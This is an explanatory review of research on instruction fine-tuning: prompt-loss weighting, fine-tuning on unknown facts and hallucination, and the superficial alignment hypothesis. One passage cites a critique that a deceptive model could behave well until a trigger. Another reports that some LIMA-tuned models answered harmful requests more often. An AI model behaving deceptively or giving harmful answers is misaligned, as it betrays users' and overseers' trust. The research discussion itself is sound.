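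Huerta-Enochian and Ko repeated the experiment with two other datasets, Dolly and UltraFeedback. The reversed versions gave the same pattern. With the original versions, whose responses were 0.8 and 1.8 times as long as the prompts, scores generally rose with the prompt weight, but the relationship was weaker. Giving the prompt some weight may therefore help with ordinary data too, though probably much less.

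### Stability, regularisation and the missing divisor

OpenAI said that a small prompt weight helps by stabilising training. Huerta-Enochian and Ko measured how much the training loss fluctuated within windows of five steps. The fluctuation jumped when the weight rose from 0 to the smallest nonzero value, then fell slowly to a minimum at 1. But several test scores were better at small weights than at 1, where the loss was steadiest. Stability is therefore unlikely to be the main reason small weights help.

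They suggest regularisation instead, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. On the reversed dataset, small non-zero prompt-loss weights left the parameters closer to the base model's than either full masking or weights above 0.1 did. Weights above 0.1 reduced memorisation. At lower weights, the models reproduced most of their training responses, scoring near 80 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share.

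Huerta-Enochian and Ko also tried four other regularisers, including dropout and weight decay. With Llama 2, the best of these reached 0.837 on the rescaled average, compared with 0.894 for the best prompt weight. On the plain average, all five methods were within half a point of each other, so most of the prompt weight's advantage comes from the rescaling, which magnified small differences.

They don't say how they normalised the weighted loss, only that they changed the training software to accept a weight for each token. Their results suggest that the normalisation could matter. At the smallest non-zero weight, 0.0005, all 179 prompt tokens together count for less than a tenth of one response token, so training should be almost the same as with a full mask. But the loss fluctuated much more, and the parameters ended up closer to the base model's.

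A change of divisor could explain both results. If the software divides by the number of tokens with a non-zero weight, the response's part of the loss shrinks to about 8% of its previous size and varies with the share of response tokens in each batch, so the loss fluctuates more. The gradients also become more uneven in size, which makes AdamW take smaller steps on average. This is only an inference, but some of the apparent benefit of very small weights may not come from learning from the prompt.

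### Training on the whole example

Shi and colleagues compared only two settings, a full mask and no mask, and left the template's tokens out of the loss in both. They summed the token losses instead of averaging them, so removing the mask added the prompt's loss without changing the response's contribution. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B, in order of prompt length relative to response length. All the datasets except LIMA are subsets of larger collections, and the last three were selected to help with particular tests.

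| Training data | Examples | Prompt length ÷ response length | AlpacaEval 1.0, masked | AlpacaEval 1.0, unmasked | Mean of 18 tasks, masked | Mean of 18 tasks, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,030 | 0.09 | 33.06 | 32.94 | 48.79 | 49.60 |
| Dolly, larger selection | 9,229 | 0.30 | 21.54 | 30.77 | 45.54 | 48.00 |
| Alpaca selection | 5,305 | 0.57 | 16.29 | 19.52 | 45.29 | 47.47 |
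| Dolly, smaller selection | 2,996 | 0.64 | 13.42 | 15.11 | 46.58 | 48.95 |
| For BIG-Bench Hard | 13,533 | 3.3 | 36.20 | 44.15 | 48.28 | 49.15 |
| For multilingual questions | 13,533 | 5.9 | 5.12 | 10.10 | 48.21 | 48.70 |
| For exam questions | 13,533 | 26 | 4.42 | 9.78 | 47.18 | 47.84 |

Removing the mask raised the mean task score for all seven datasets and the AlpacaEval win rate for six. Shi and colleagues emphasise that the win rate more than doubled in the best case, the exam-question dataset. But the model trained on that dataset still lost about 90% of its comparisons. The win rate rose by the most points (9.2) for the larger Dolly selection, whose responses are more than three times as long as its prompts. The mean task score also rose most for the three datasets from Dolly and Alpaca, which have fairly short prompts.

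So these seven datasets don't show that removing the mask helps mainly when prompts are long. The evidence for that comes more from other experiments. Removing the mask helped more on a dataset of questions about scientific papers, whose prompts are 25 times as long as its responses, than on Tülu 2, a large general mixture whose prompts are about half as long as its responses. Shi and colleagues also drew samples of 1,000 to 35,000 examples from Tülu 2, keeping prompts about ten times as long as responses, and found that removing the mask helped more with smaller samples.

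Training on LIMA without the mask gave almost the same AlpacaEval win rate as training with it, even though the dataset has only 1,030 examples. Prompts make up 9% of LIMA's tokens, so removing the mask changes the training very little. Removing the mask therefore seems to help with a small dataset only if prompts are a substantial part of the text.

In a later test, Shi and colleagues replaced the selected examples with random samples of the same size from the same collections. Removing the mask raised the MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0 and mean task scores for all four samples. The mean task score rose by less than a point each time, but such consistent results are hard to attribute to chance.

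### Does the prompt prevent overfitting?

Shi and colleagues attribute their gains to reduced overfitting. The exam-question dataset has about 110,000 response tokens, most of them in very short answers that a model can quickly memorise. Including the prompts in the loss gives the model about three million tokens to predict, and much of that text is harder to memorise.

They tested this in three ways. First, they trained models on LIMA with and without masking the prompt, then measured the loss on responses alone. The unmasked model had a higher loss on its training examples (1.45, compared with 1.37) but a lower loss on a sample from Tülu 2 (1.17, compared with 1.32). Second, they had models answer their own training prompts, and for all seven datasets the unmasked models' answers were less similar to the training responses. Third, they trained models for repeated passes through the data,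 and scores on the standard tasks generally fell less when the loss included the prompt.

All three results fit the explanation, but it has limits. On LIMA, the loss on new responses fell by 0.15 while the win rate didn't improve, so less overfitting doesn't necessarily produce answers that a judge prefers. In the original LIMA experiment, perplexity also didn't correlate with answer quality.

Another regulariser, NEFTune, adds random noise to the token embeddings during training. It raised the AlpacaEval 1.0 win rate for six of the seven datasets, and for two of them it helped more than removing the mask. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the training data harder to memorise, whatever the method. Combining the two did better still for six datasets, so their effects probably aren't identical.

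Penalizing the model for moving away from the base model's predictions was less useful. At full strength, the penalty kept the LIMA-tuned model's task scores close to the base model's but cut its AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 2.58% to 0.06%. At a tenth or a hundredth of that strength, it hardly changed the task scores or the win rate. Shi and colleagues didn't test strengths between a tenth and full, where a better balance might exist.

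### The best of 35 settings

Chatterjee and colleagues varied the weights of both the prompt and the response in the loss. They fine-tuned five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters separately on LIMA, on a cleaned version of Alpaca, and on 150,000 examples from Tülu 2. They tried 35 combinations of weights for each of the 15 pairs of model and dataset, for a total of 525 models. They averaged each model's scores on five benchmarks and found that the best combination beat standard masking by 6.55% on average. Standard masking was not the best setting for any pair.

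The average is misleading because a few large gains dominate it. Six of the 15 gains were above 10%, while the other nine were about 4% or less. One gain, reported as 1.04%, appears to be a misprint, since a rise from 48.85 to 50.87 is 4.1%. With this corrected, the mean gain is 6.8% and the median is 2.6%.

A more serious problem is that the comparison sets the best of 35 scores against one fixed score. Suppose the weights made no difference at all and scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The best of 35 scores would still beat the standard setting by about $2.1\sigma$ on average. Standard masking would be the best setting for any one pair only one time in 35, so the probability that it never wins in 15 pairs is

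$$\left(\frac{34}{35}\right)^{15} \approx 0.65$$

The finding that standard masking never won is therefore what one should expect even if the weights don't matter.

One result suggests how large $\sigma$ might be. For Mistral-7B on Tülu 2, the best setting gave the prompt no weight and the response a weight below 1. That only rescales the loss, so the model should be almost the same as with standard masking, but it scored 64.69 and standard masking scored 63.69. If $\sigma$ is one point, the best of 35 settings should come out about two points ahead by chance, and nine of the 15 gains are no larger than that.

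The other six gains range from 3 to almost 11 points and are less likely to be due to chance. The largest was for Mistral-7B on the cleaned Alpaca data, where the score rose from 53.24 to 64.02 with a prompt weight of 0.6 and a response weight of 0.4. But there was only one run per setting, so an unusually poor run with standard masking could produce such a gap. Repeating the standard and best settings several times would show whether the gap is real.

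Chatterjee and colleagues also counted which weights did best on each benchmark separately, for a total of 75 cases. They recommend a low to moderate prompt weight and a moderate to high response weight. The last column below shows how often each outcome would occur if all 35 settings were equally good.

| Best setting | Share of the 75 cases | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt weight of 0 | 43% | 14% |
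| Prompt weight of 0.6 or less | 81% | 66% |
| Response weight of 1 | 24% | 17% |
| Response weight of 0.4 or more | 73% | 69% |

The high response weights that the paper recommends performed best only slightly more often than chance would predict. Masked settings performed best in 43% of the 75 cases, three times the share expected by chance, although the paper presents the other 57% as strong evidence against ignoring the prompt. The cases aren't independent, because each model took all five tests, but the results support masking more strongly than the paper's conclusion suggests.

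A later stage of the experiment provides a fairer test. Chatterjee and colleagues trained all the models further with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The best of the 35 settings, again picked after seeing the scores, beat standard masking by 8.0% on average. The setting that had been best before this stage beat it by only 2.4%. The second figure is more reliable because they chose that setting before seeing the new scores. It isn't fully independent of the first stage, though, because a model that scored well by chance there starts the second stage with the same parameters.

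They also looked for features of the data that predict the best prompt weight. They report a correlation that suggests the weight should be higher when responses are long relative to prompts. The two earlier studies concluded the opposite. But the correlation is based on only three datasets, and a rank correlation of three items without ties can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The reported 0.5 is the weakest possible result, so it doesn't seriously challenge the earlier studies.

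### Training only on prompts

Some of the 525 models had a response weight of zero, so they learned to predict only prompts. Those trained on Tülu 2 still outperformed their base models on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. Those trained on LIMA or Alpaca improved mostly on IFEval, which uses software to check whether an answer obeys instructions such as a word limit.

This looks like the reverse of Hewitt and colleagues' response tuning, which used only the answers. One possible explanation is that prompts often come from the same kinds of text as helpful answers, so learning to predict them also makes such answers more likely. Some prompts in instruction datasets also contain worked examples, so a model trained on them does learn from some answers. Chatterjee and colleagues didn't test either explanation. The lack of improvement on AlpacaEval suggests that prompts alone don't teach a model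 to write the kind of answer people want from an assistant.

They also found that standard masking made the models worse at predicting prompts but, in most cases, hardly changed the probability the models gave to correct responses. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that this harms the models' understanding of instructions. It might, but a model trained with masking still learns to read prompts through the loss on its responses.

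### Later comparisons

Results from newer studies of masking conflict, and the differences are mostly small. Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30,000 synthetic mathematics problems in nine languages. Average accuracy on seven test languages was 39.4% without masking and 38.7% with it. In the five African languages, the model trained without masking scored about two percentage points higher. The researchers suggest that predicting the prompts helped the model learn languages it had seen little of.

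That is plausible, but the results by language are mixed. The unmasked model did better in Yoruba, Swahili and Zulu, while the masked one did better in Igbo, Hausa, English and French. Each language had only 250 questions, so a score of 25% has a standard error of almost three points. The largest difference was six points, in Yoruba. The overall difference of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance.

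*Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini, 2026) compares two versions of a model trained to write film dialogue for characters with short biographies. One was trained with loss on every token, including the biographies, and the other with loss only on the character's final turn. A judge tried to match each character's lines to one of three biographies. In all four versions of this test, the judge identified the unmasked model's characters at least as often as the masked model's, and up to four percentage points more often. But the unmasked model's characters used rare words from their own biographies slightly more often, in 2.9% of dialogues compared with 2.7%. Occhipinti and colleagues chose the masked version because it copied less on two of their three measures. Training a model to predict biographies could well encourage it to repeat them.

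In the development of SmolLM3, a small open model, masking all but the assistant's tokens gave small but consistent gains, particularly on IFEval, according to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). In the experiments by Chatterjee and colleagues, the best prompt weight for IFEval averaged 0.48, the highest of any benchmark. The models and data differed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, but they make it hard to say that either choice is generally better for following instructions.

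*Post-Reasoning* (2026) reports a related experiment that masked part of the response instead of the prompt. Models were trained on answers with a justification, with loss either on both parts or only on the justification. Leaving the answer out of the loss raised accuracy by 0.8 to 4.2 points in all nine combinations of three models and three tests, averaged over three runs each. This isn't direct evidence about masking prompts, but it shows that more target tokens don't always make a better model, even when the model has to write those tokens itself.

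### Choosing a prompt weight

The same prompt weight has very different effects on different datasets. If an average example has $P$ prompt tokens and $R$ response tokens, and the response has a weight of 1, the prompt's share of the total weight is

$$s = \frac{\lambda_p P}{\lambda_p P + R}$$

where $\lambda_p$ is the prompt weight. The table shows this share for four of the datasets above.

| Training data | Prompt tokens | Response tokens | Share at weight 0.01 | Share at weight 0.1 | Share at weight 1 |
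|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 42 | 443 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| Dolly, larger selection | 17 | 57 | 0.3% | 3% | 23% |
| Reversed Alpaca | 179 | 15 | 11% | 55% | 92% |
| For exam questions | 217 | 8 | 21% | 72% | 96% |

Masking is a reasonable default for data like LIMA because even full weight on the prompt changes little. It is not a safe rule for all data, since the win rate for the larger Dolly selection rose by nine points when the prompt counted toward the loss, even though prompts were less than a quarter of the text.

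With long prompts and short responses, a prompt loss weight between 0.01 and 0.1 is worth trying, especially if there are only a few thousand examples. Huerta-Enochian and Ko also fitted a model that predicts the best weight from the ratio of response length to prompt length. It gave about 0.16 when responses were no longer than prompts and 0.24 when they were twice as long. Above that ratio, the predicted differences were mostly negligible. They describe this as an exercise rather than firm guidance, and based it only on versions of Alpaca.

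The content of the prompts matters as well as their length. Computing loss on the prompt is more likely to help if prompts contain text the model should learn to write, such as good answers or a language it handles poorly. It is less likely to help if they consist mostly of repeated system messages or other text the model only needs to read. Judging by the Tülu 2 samples, any benefit will probably be smaller with tens of thousands of examples or more.

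A developer who wants to test this should first train the standard masked model several times with different random seeds, to see how much scores vary by chance. The loss should be divided by the sum of the token weights. The developer should also choose the prompt weight using one set of test questions and measure the gain on another, because the best of several noisy scores will almost always look like an improvement.

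## Can a few thousand examples teach new facts?

Fine-tuning trains a model to produce the facts in its example responses, including facts it didn't learn in pretraining. But a few thousand ordinary examples teach new facts poorly, and they can make the model worse at questions it could answer before. The reasons are easier to understand if we separate storing a fact, recalling it when a question is worded differently, and attempting an answer at all.

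In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) define storage and recall by a model's behaviour. Write $g(q)$ for the share of a model's answers to question $q$ that are correct. For a fact $f$,

$$\text{stored: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for some } q \in E_f \qquad\quad \text{recalled: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for all } q \in Q_f$$

The prompts in $E_f$ include the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the fact, so the model works from text much like its pretraining data. The four questions in $Q_f$ come without the passage, and two of them ask about the fact in reverse. A model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band when asked who first played at that club.

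Whether a model answers or refuses is separate from both. It can write a confident biography of a person it has stored nothing about, or refuse even when it has stored plenty.

### Training on facts the model doesn't know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, on 6,142 questions with short answers, such as where a person was born. Every run used the same number of questions, but the share about facts the base model didn't know ranged from none to all.

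To find out what the base model knew, they asked it each question using ten different prompts, each with four worked examples. They took the most probable answer and 16 random samples from each prompt, which gave 170 answers per question. A fact was "highly known" if the most probable answer was right with all ten prompts, and "maybe known" if it was right with only some. It was "weakly known" if only random samples were right, and "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong. This tests recall, so the base model may have stored some of the "unknown" facts in a form that these prompts didn't elicit.

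The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data. By then the model could answer most of the known training questions but only a small share of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it could answer all of them. The table shows the effect on other facts. Each row shows a model trained on one category, and none of the test questions appeared in training.

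| Training facts | All test questions, at the peak | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known questions, at the peak | Highly known questions, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got 44% of the highly known test questions wrong, although the base model had answered them reliably. Long training alone can't explain this, because the models trained on highly known or maybe known facts lost almost no accuracy. Maybe known facts, which the base model had answered less reliably, were the most useful to train on. Accuracy on other maybe known facts was 69.9% after training on them and 60.1% after training on highly known facts, so fine-tuning can improve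 recall without adding any facts.

Gekhman and colleagues also trained on mixtures of known and unknown facts, and fitted a formula to the results after each pass:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, as shares of the whole dataset. If half the examples are unknown, learning them all should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy for that mixture fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes, which matches well, but the formula was fitted partly to that same run. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of facts that the training data didn't cover, such as who founded a company, though the coefficient on $u$ was only −3.0 there.

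Few developers train for 50 passes, and LIMA's final checkpoint came from between the fifth and tenth passes. Stopping at the peak avoids most of the harm, but the model hasn't learned most of the new facts by then.

### Learning to guess

Several researchers, including John Schulman, had already suggested that training a model on unknown facts teaches it to make claims it has no basis for. Suppose a training example has a question about an obscure poet's birthplace and the answer "Leeds", but the base model never learned that fact. The model can't lower the loss by recalling the answer, but it can by confidently naming a plausible town. It may then do the same for other poets.

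Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, make this idea precise. If a model can't tell the unfamiliar examples apart, the best it can do is to give one "blind guess" for all of them:

$$P_{\text{guess}} = \arg\min_{P} \; -\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \log P(y_i)$$

The solution gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the answers in those examples. Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were split equally between B and C, while those to familiar questions included all four letters. On new questions, the tuned model usually chose the right letter when the subject was familiar. The less familiar the subject, the closer its answers came to an even split between B and C.

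They also fine-tuned the model on trivia questions, replacing the answers to unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". The tuned model said "I don't know" mostly to unfamiliar questions. In a control, they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to questions chosen without regard to familiarity, and the model's refusals did not depend on what it knew. The first result therefore depended on which questions were paired with "I don't know". The base model must already have had some internal signal of whether a question was familiar, and the examples determined how the model used it.

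Gekhman and colleagues tried the same replacement on their half-unknown dataset. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8% and stayed there after 50 passes. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so correct answers fell from 43% to about 36% of the total, and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

### Forgetting through interference

Guessing explains errors on unfamiliar questions better than it explains the loss of highly known facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue that the main cause of that loss is interference, in which learning a new fact disturbs stored facts about similar things. They repeated the earlier experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts the model already knew well peaked at 93% and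 then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones, but didn't fall when they left the unknown facts out of training.

They then taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points after training on the invented names and by 2.1 after training on the codes. Names that mixed the two caused a drop between these. With a million new facts, accuracy fell by 39 points with the invented names and by no more than 4 with the codes.

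If the model were simply learning to guess, Kaplan and colleagues reason, codes should do as much harm as names. They explain the difference with a simplified model of memory. Each subject has an internal representation $k$, and learning a fact about subject $j$ changes the score of an answer for another subject $h$ by

$$\delta = \eta \times (\text{a term that depends on the answers}) \times \langle k_j, k_h \rangle$$

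where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Bergadena and Milan have similar representations, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece. The random code has a less similar representation and pushes much less. This is a special case of the gradient account of fine-tuning, with the similarity of two subjects in place of the similarity of two prompts.

The experiment doesn't rule out learned guessing, because a model could learn to guess about things with ordinary names and treat random codes as a different kind of question. The two explanations also mostly concern different errors, since Kang and colleagues studied questions the model could never answer and Kaplan and colleagues studied questions it used to answer. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues found both problems in small models trained on invented biographies. The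 models made overconfident predictions about unseen people as soon as they began to learn facts about individuals, and fine-tuning on new people quickly corrupted what they had stored about the earlier ones.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced interference by penalizing the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy that had learned the question format but no new facts. This cut the loss in accuracy from 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. A model can also learn the question format with almost no new facts. When the researchers updated only the attention layers, it learned the format but only 1% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on other facts stayed at 93%.

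### New facts in ordinary instruction data

Instruction datasets are less extreme than these experiments, because the base model has already learned most of their facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) broke the answers in 3,468 crowd-written examples into separate claims and tested the Qwen3-4B base model on each one. By their test, the model had already learned 79% of the claims that required knowledge.

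They then trained three versions of the model on the same 2,079 prompts, with answers that kept only known claims, only unknown claims, or equal numbers of both. In each version, 302 of the answers were refusals. The table shows the results when the models wrote biographies of 500 people. The figures for unsupported claims are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Known share of claims in training | Refusals | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Unsupported claims | Supported share |
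|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,500 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,500 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,700 | 39.1% |

The refusals are the most interesting result, because all three models trained on the same number of them. Kang and colleagues' account suggests an explanation. When every other answer contains only known claims, refusals are the only training responses to unfamiliar subjects, so the model learns to refuse when a subject is unfamiliar. When the other answers also contain unknown claims, most of the training responses to unfamiliar subjects are confident assertions. Accuracy improved partly because a model that refuses to write about obscure people is left with easier ones. The model trained only on known claims also made over a third fewer supported claims than the model trained on an even mixture.

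Ordinary instruction tuning can cause little loss of stored facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained a Qwen 2.5 model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on a set of known facts ended at 79.5%, down from 82.0% for the base model. Updating only the attention layers raised accuracy to 86.0%, but a judge preferred the answers less often.

An earlier experiment shows how easily people can mistake a change in style for a gain in knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT used a list, the tuned model also used one 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the base model. Nearly all the tuned model's answers had an authoritative tone, but its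 knowledge didn't improve. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Conversations with ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 trivia questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

Part of the fall after training on conversations may come from the scoring, which requires an exact match and penalises a chatty answer even if it contains the right name. The gain in the last row could come from facts learned from the 6,000 examples, if some of the trivia overlapped with the test, or from practice at recalling facts and giving them briefly. Gudibande and colleagues didn't separate these effects, but they did find that a larger base model helped much more than additional conversations.

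### Why one statement of a fact is not enough

A model may answer a training question correctly without being able to use the fact elsewhere. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied this in *Physics of Language Models* with 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They pretrained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on questions about the rest.

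With one biography per person, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Fine-tuning on 300,000 questions, six about each of 50,000 people, couldn't fix this. With five biographies per person that varied in wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Five biographies that varied only in wording gave 41%, and five that varied only in the order of the same six sentences gave 70%.

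To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each person's details from the model's activations partway through a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier could do little better than guess the employer until the word just before it. The model had learned to predict the employer from the preceding birth date, city and university, and a question that gives only the person's name lacks those cues. When the model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier could predict the employer as soon as the name had appeared.

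A model doesn't need paraphrases of every fact. When only some of the people had varied biographies, accuracy also rose for those who had just one, presumably because the model had learned to attach facts to names. Adding questions about half the people to the pretraining data raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even with one biography each. Base models trained partly on instruction data may benefit in the same way.

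### How much text it takes

Fine-tuning can add knowledge if developers build the data for that purpose. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. Before training, the model correctly answered 39.5% of multiple-choice questions about them, compared with 25% for guessing. Training on the texts themselves lowered the score.

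Yang and colleagues then had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each text and write about how each pair or group of three was related. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times as much text as the originals and 600 times as much as LIMA. After training on all of it, the model scored 56.2%, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text. Training on simple paraphrases was less effective. The base model scored 60.4% when software looked up relevant passages for it, so a developer who can use such a system may not need the training. After they instruction-tuned the trained model, it could summarise the books without their text in the prompt.

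More recent methods also use a lot of text for each fact, but the amount varies. In *SPA* (2026), five synthetic texts per source passage gave 58.2% accuracy on questions about 200 passages. The researchers considered this insufficient and went up to 3,200 texts per passage. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), Lin, Berges and colleagues had a model devise its own ways of studying the source documents. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the results correctly answered 66% of a set of difficult questions based on Wikipedia, compared with about 16% for plain fine-tuning. The method in *DKL* (2026) needs less synthetic data. Its performance changed by 2.24% when the amount increased eightfold, compared with more than 10% for an older method.

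*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used 200 to 300 short generated documents per subject in each language, averaging about 20 tokens each, to teach facts about invented subjects. Five had been enough for Allen-Zhu and Li, but the researchers wanted something closer to natural text. At their rate, 3,000 examples would cover only 10 to 15 subjects in one language. A few thousand examples can therefore teach new facts, but only a few, and a general instruction dataset rarely contains the same obscure fact twice.

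### Storage and recall in newer models

Calderon and colleagues applied their definitions to 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, two leading models from 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Models stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often, with a gap that was often more than 25 percentage points.

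For facts like these, training that improves recall can help more than training that adds facts. The storage test may overcount what a model has stored, because a capable model might sometimes guess the missing fact from the passage, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. Developers are also especially likely to use Wikipedia in pretraining. A model would still have to store a company's internal documents or last week's news before it could recall them.

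Later stages of training also affect whether a model answers. Becker and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo 3 7B on the same 500 biographies. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused 9 of them, and 31% of its claims were supported. After preference training and reinforcement learning, it refused 229, and 52% of its claims were supported. The number of supported claims rose only slightly, from 4,638 to 4,860, so the later stages seem to have mainly taught the model when to hold back, rather than more facts about the people.

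## Is it true that instruction tuning teaches only format?

Instruction tuning teaches more than format, if "format" means only what an answer looks like. It also changes which answer a model chooses, and training on more examples keeps raising scores in mathematics and reasoning after the model gets the layout right. A weaker claim, that tuning mainly makes abilities from pretraining easier to use, has much better support, but its supporters have not specified what result would count against it.

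### The hypothesis and its undefined words

The superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues is that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that what it learns from alignment is which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model "sufficiently".

*LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* doesn't define knowledge, capability or "sufficiently", and much of the later disagreement comes from that. Suppose a base model solves 15 of 100 mathematics problems and its tuned version solves 47. One reader can say that the base model had the capability and tuning made it more reliable, while another can say that a model that fails 85 times in 100 doesn't have it. Knowledge is just as hard to define, since a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it when someone words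 the question differently.

The word "subdistribution" doesn't help much either. A language model gives every text some probability above zero, so anything a tuned model writes was already in the base model's distribution. In that sense, even learning a stranger's phone number from the training examples is only selecting a subdistribution. The hypothesis needs a limit on how improbable the text could have been under the base model, and Zhou and colleagues don't give one.

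An early forum critique, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, makes a similar complaint about "sufficiently". Perhaps a model that responds safely 80% of the time, as LIMA did on sensitive prompts, is good enough. It also argues that a small set of good examples can't make a model trustworthy, because a deceptive character who behaves well until some trigger could have written the same examples. This is a fair point about learning from demonstrations, but it would also apply to a million good examples, so it gives no particular reason to think a thousand are too few.

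### Format and preference

Format covers how long an answer is, whether it uses a layout such as numbered steps, and whether it ends when it is complete. Preference covers which of several available answers the model gives. A model asked how to open a locked door could explain how to pick the lock, suggest calling a locksmith, or refuse. A base model could write any of these answers, and all three could have the same length and layout. Choosing between them requires no new knowledge, but it isn't a matter of format in the ordinary sense.

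LIMA's training set taught more than format, since it included 13 refusals, but format was much easier to teach. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, fine-tuned four base models on LIMA and gave them 100 harmful requests. The table shows the share of answers that a GPT judge gave the highest harmfulness rating.

| | Base model | Tuned on LIMA | Developer's own tuned version |
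|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66% | 84% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 80% | 82% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 68% | 6% |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 29% | 17% | 0% |

LIMA tuning made the Llama models slightly or considerably more harmful and the other two less harmful. The increase may be because a base model often fails to answer at all, which is harmless, while a model that has learned to answer requests, but not which ones to refuse, does more harm. The developers' versions show that training can teach a model which requests to refuse, although the developers used far more data and other methods.

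The refusals in these models contradict the hypothesis unless "formats" includes refusals. In that case, the hypothesis is broader than its name suggests, and the evidence about layout and style covers only part of it.

### Scores that rise with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested whether a few examples are enough for tasks with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on sets of increasing size, from 100 to as many as 10,000 examples. The tasks were school mathematics (the GSM8K test), programming, instruction following that software can check, and questions that require combining two facts.

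In every case, the score $P$ roughly followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

$a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. A large $b$ means a flat curve. The table gives the scores that the fitted curves imply for Llama-3-8B and the relative gain from using ten times as many examples.

| Task and training data | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Gain from ten times the data |
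|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 36% | 48% | 35% |
| Questions that combine two facts | 21% | 28% | 34% |
| Checkable instructions (Conifer, similar to the test) | 46% | 56% | 21% |
| Checkable instructions (Dolly, general requests) | 38% | 43% | 12% |
| Programming | 33% | 36% | 10% |

Mathematics scores keep improving at a useful rate, while programming scores improve slowly. The power law can't hold indefinitely, because the mathematics curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples. Each curve also rests on a handful of dataset sizes, too few to distinguish a power law from other slowly rising curves. But the finding that a hundred or a thousand examples are too few to bring these scores to their maximum doesn't depend on the exact formula.

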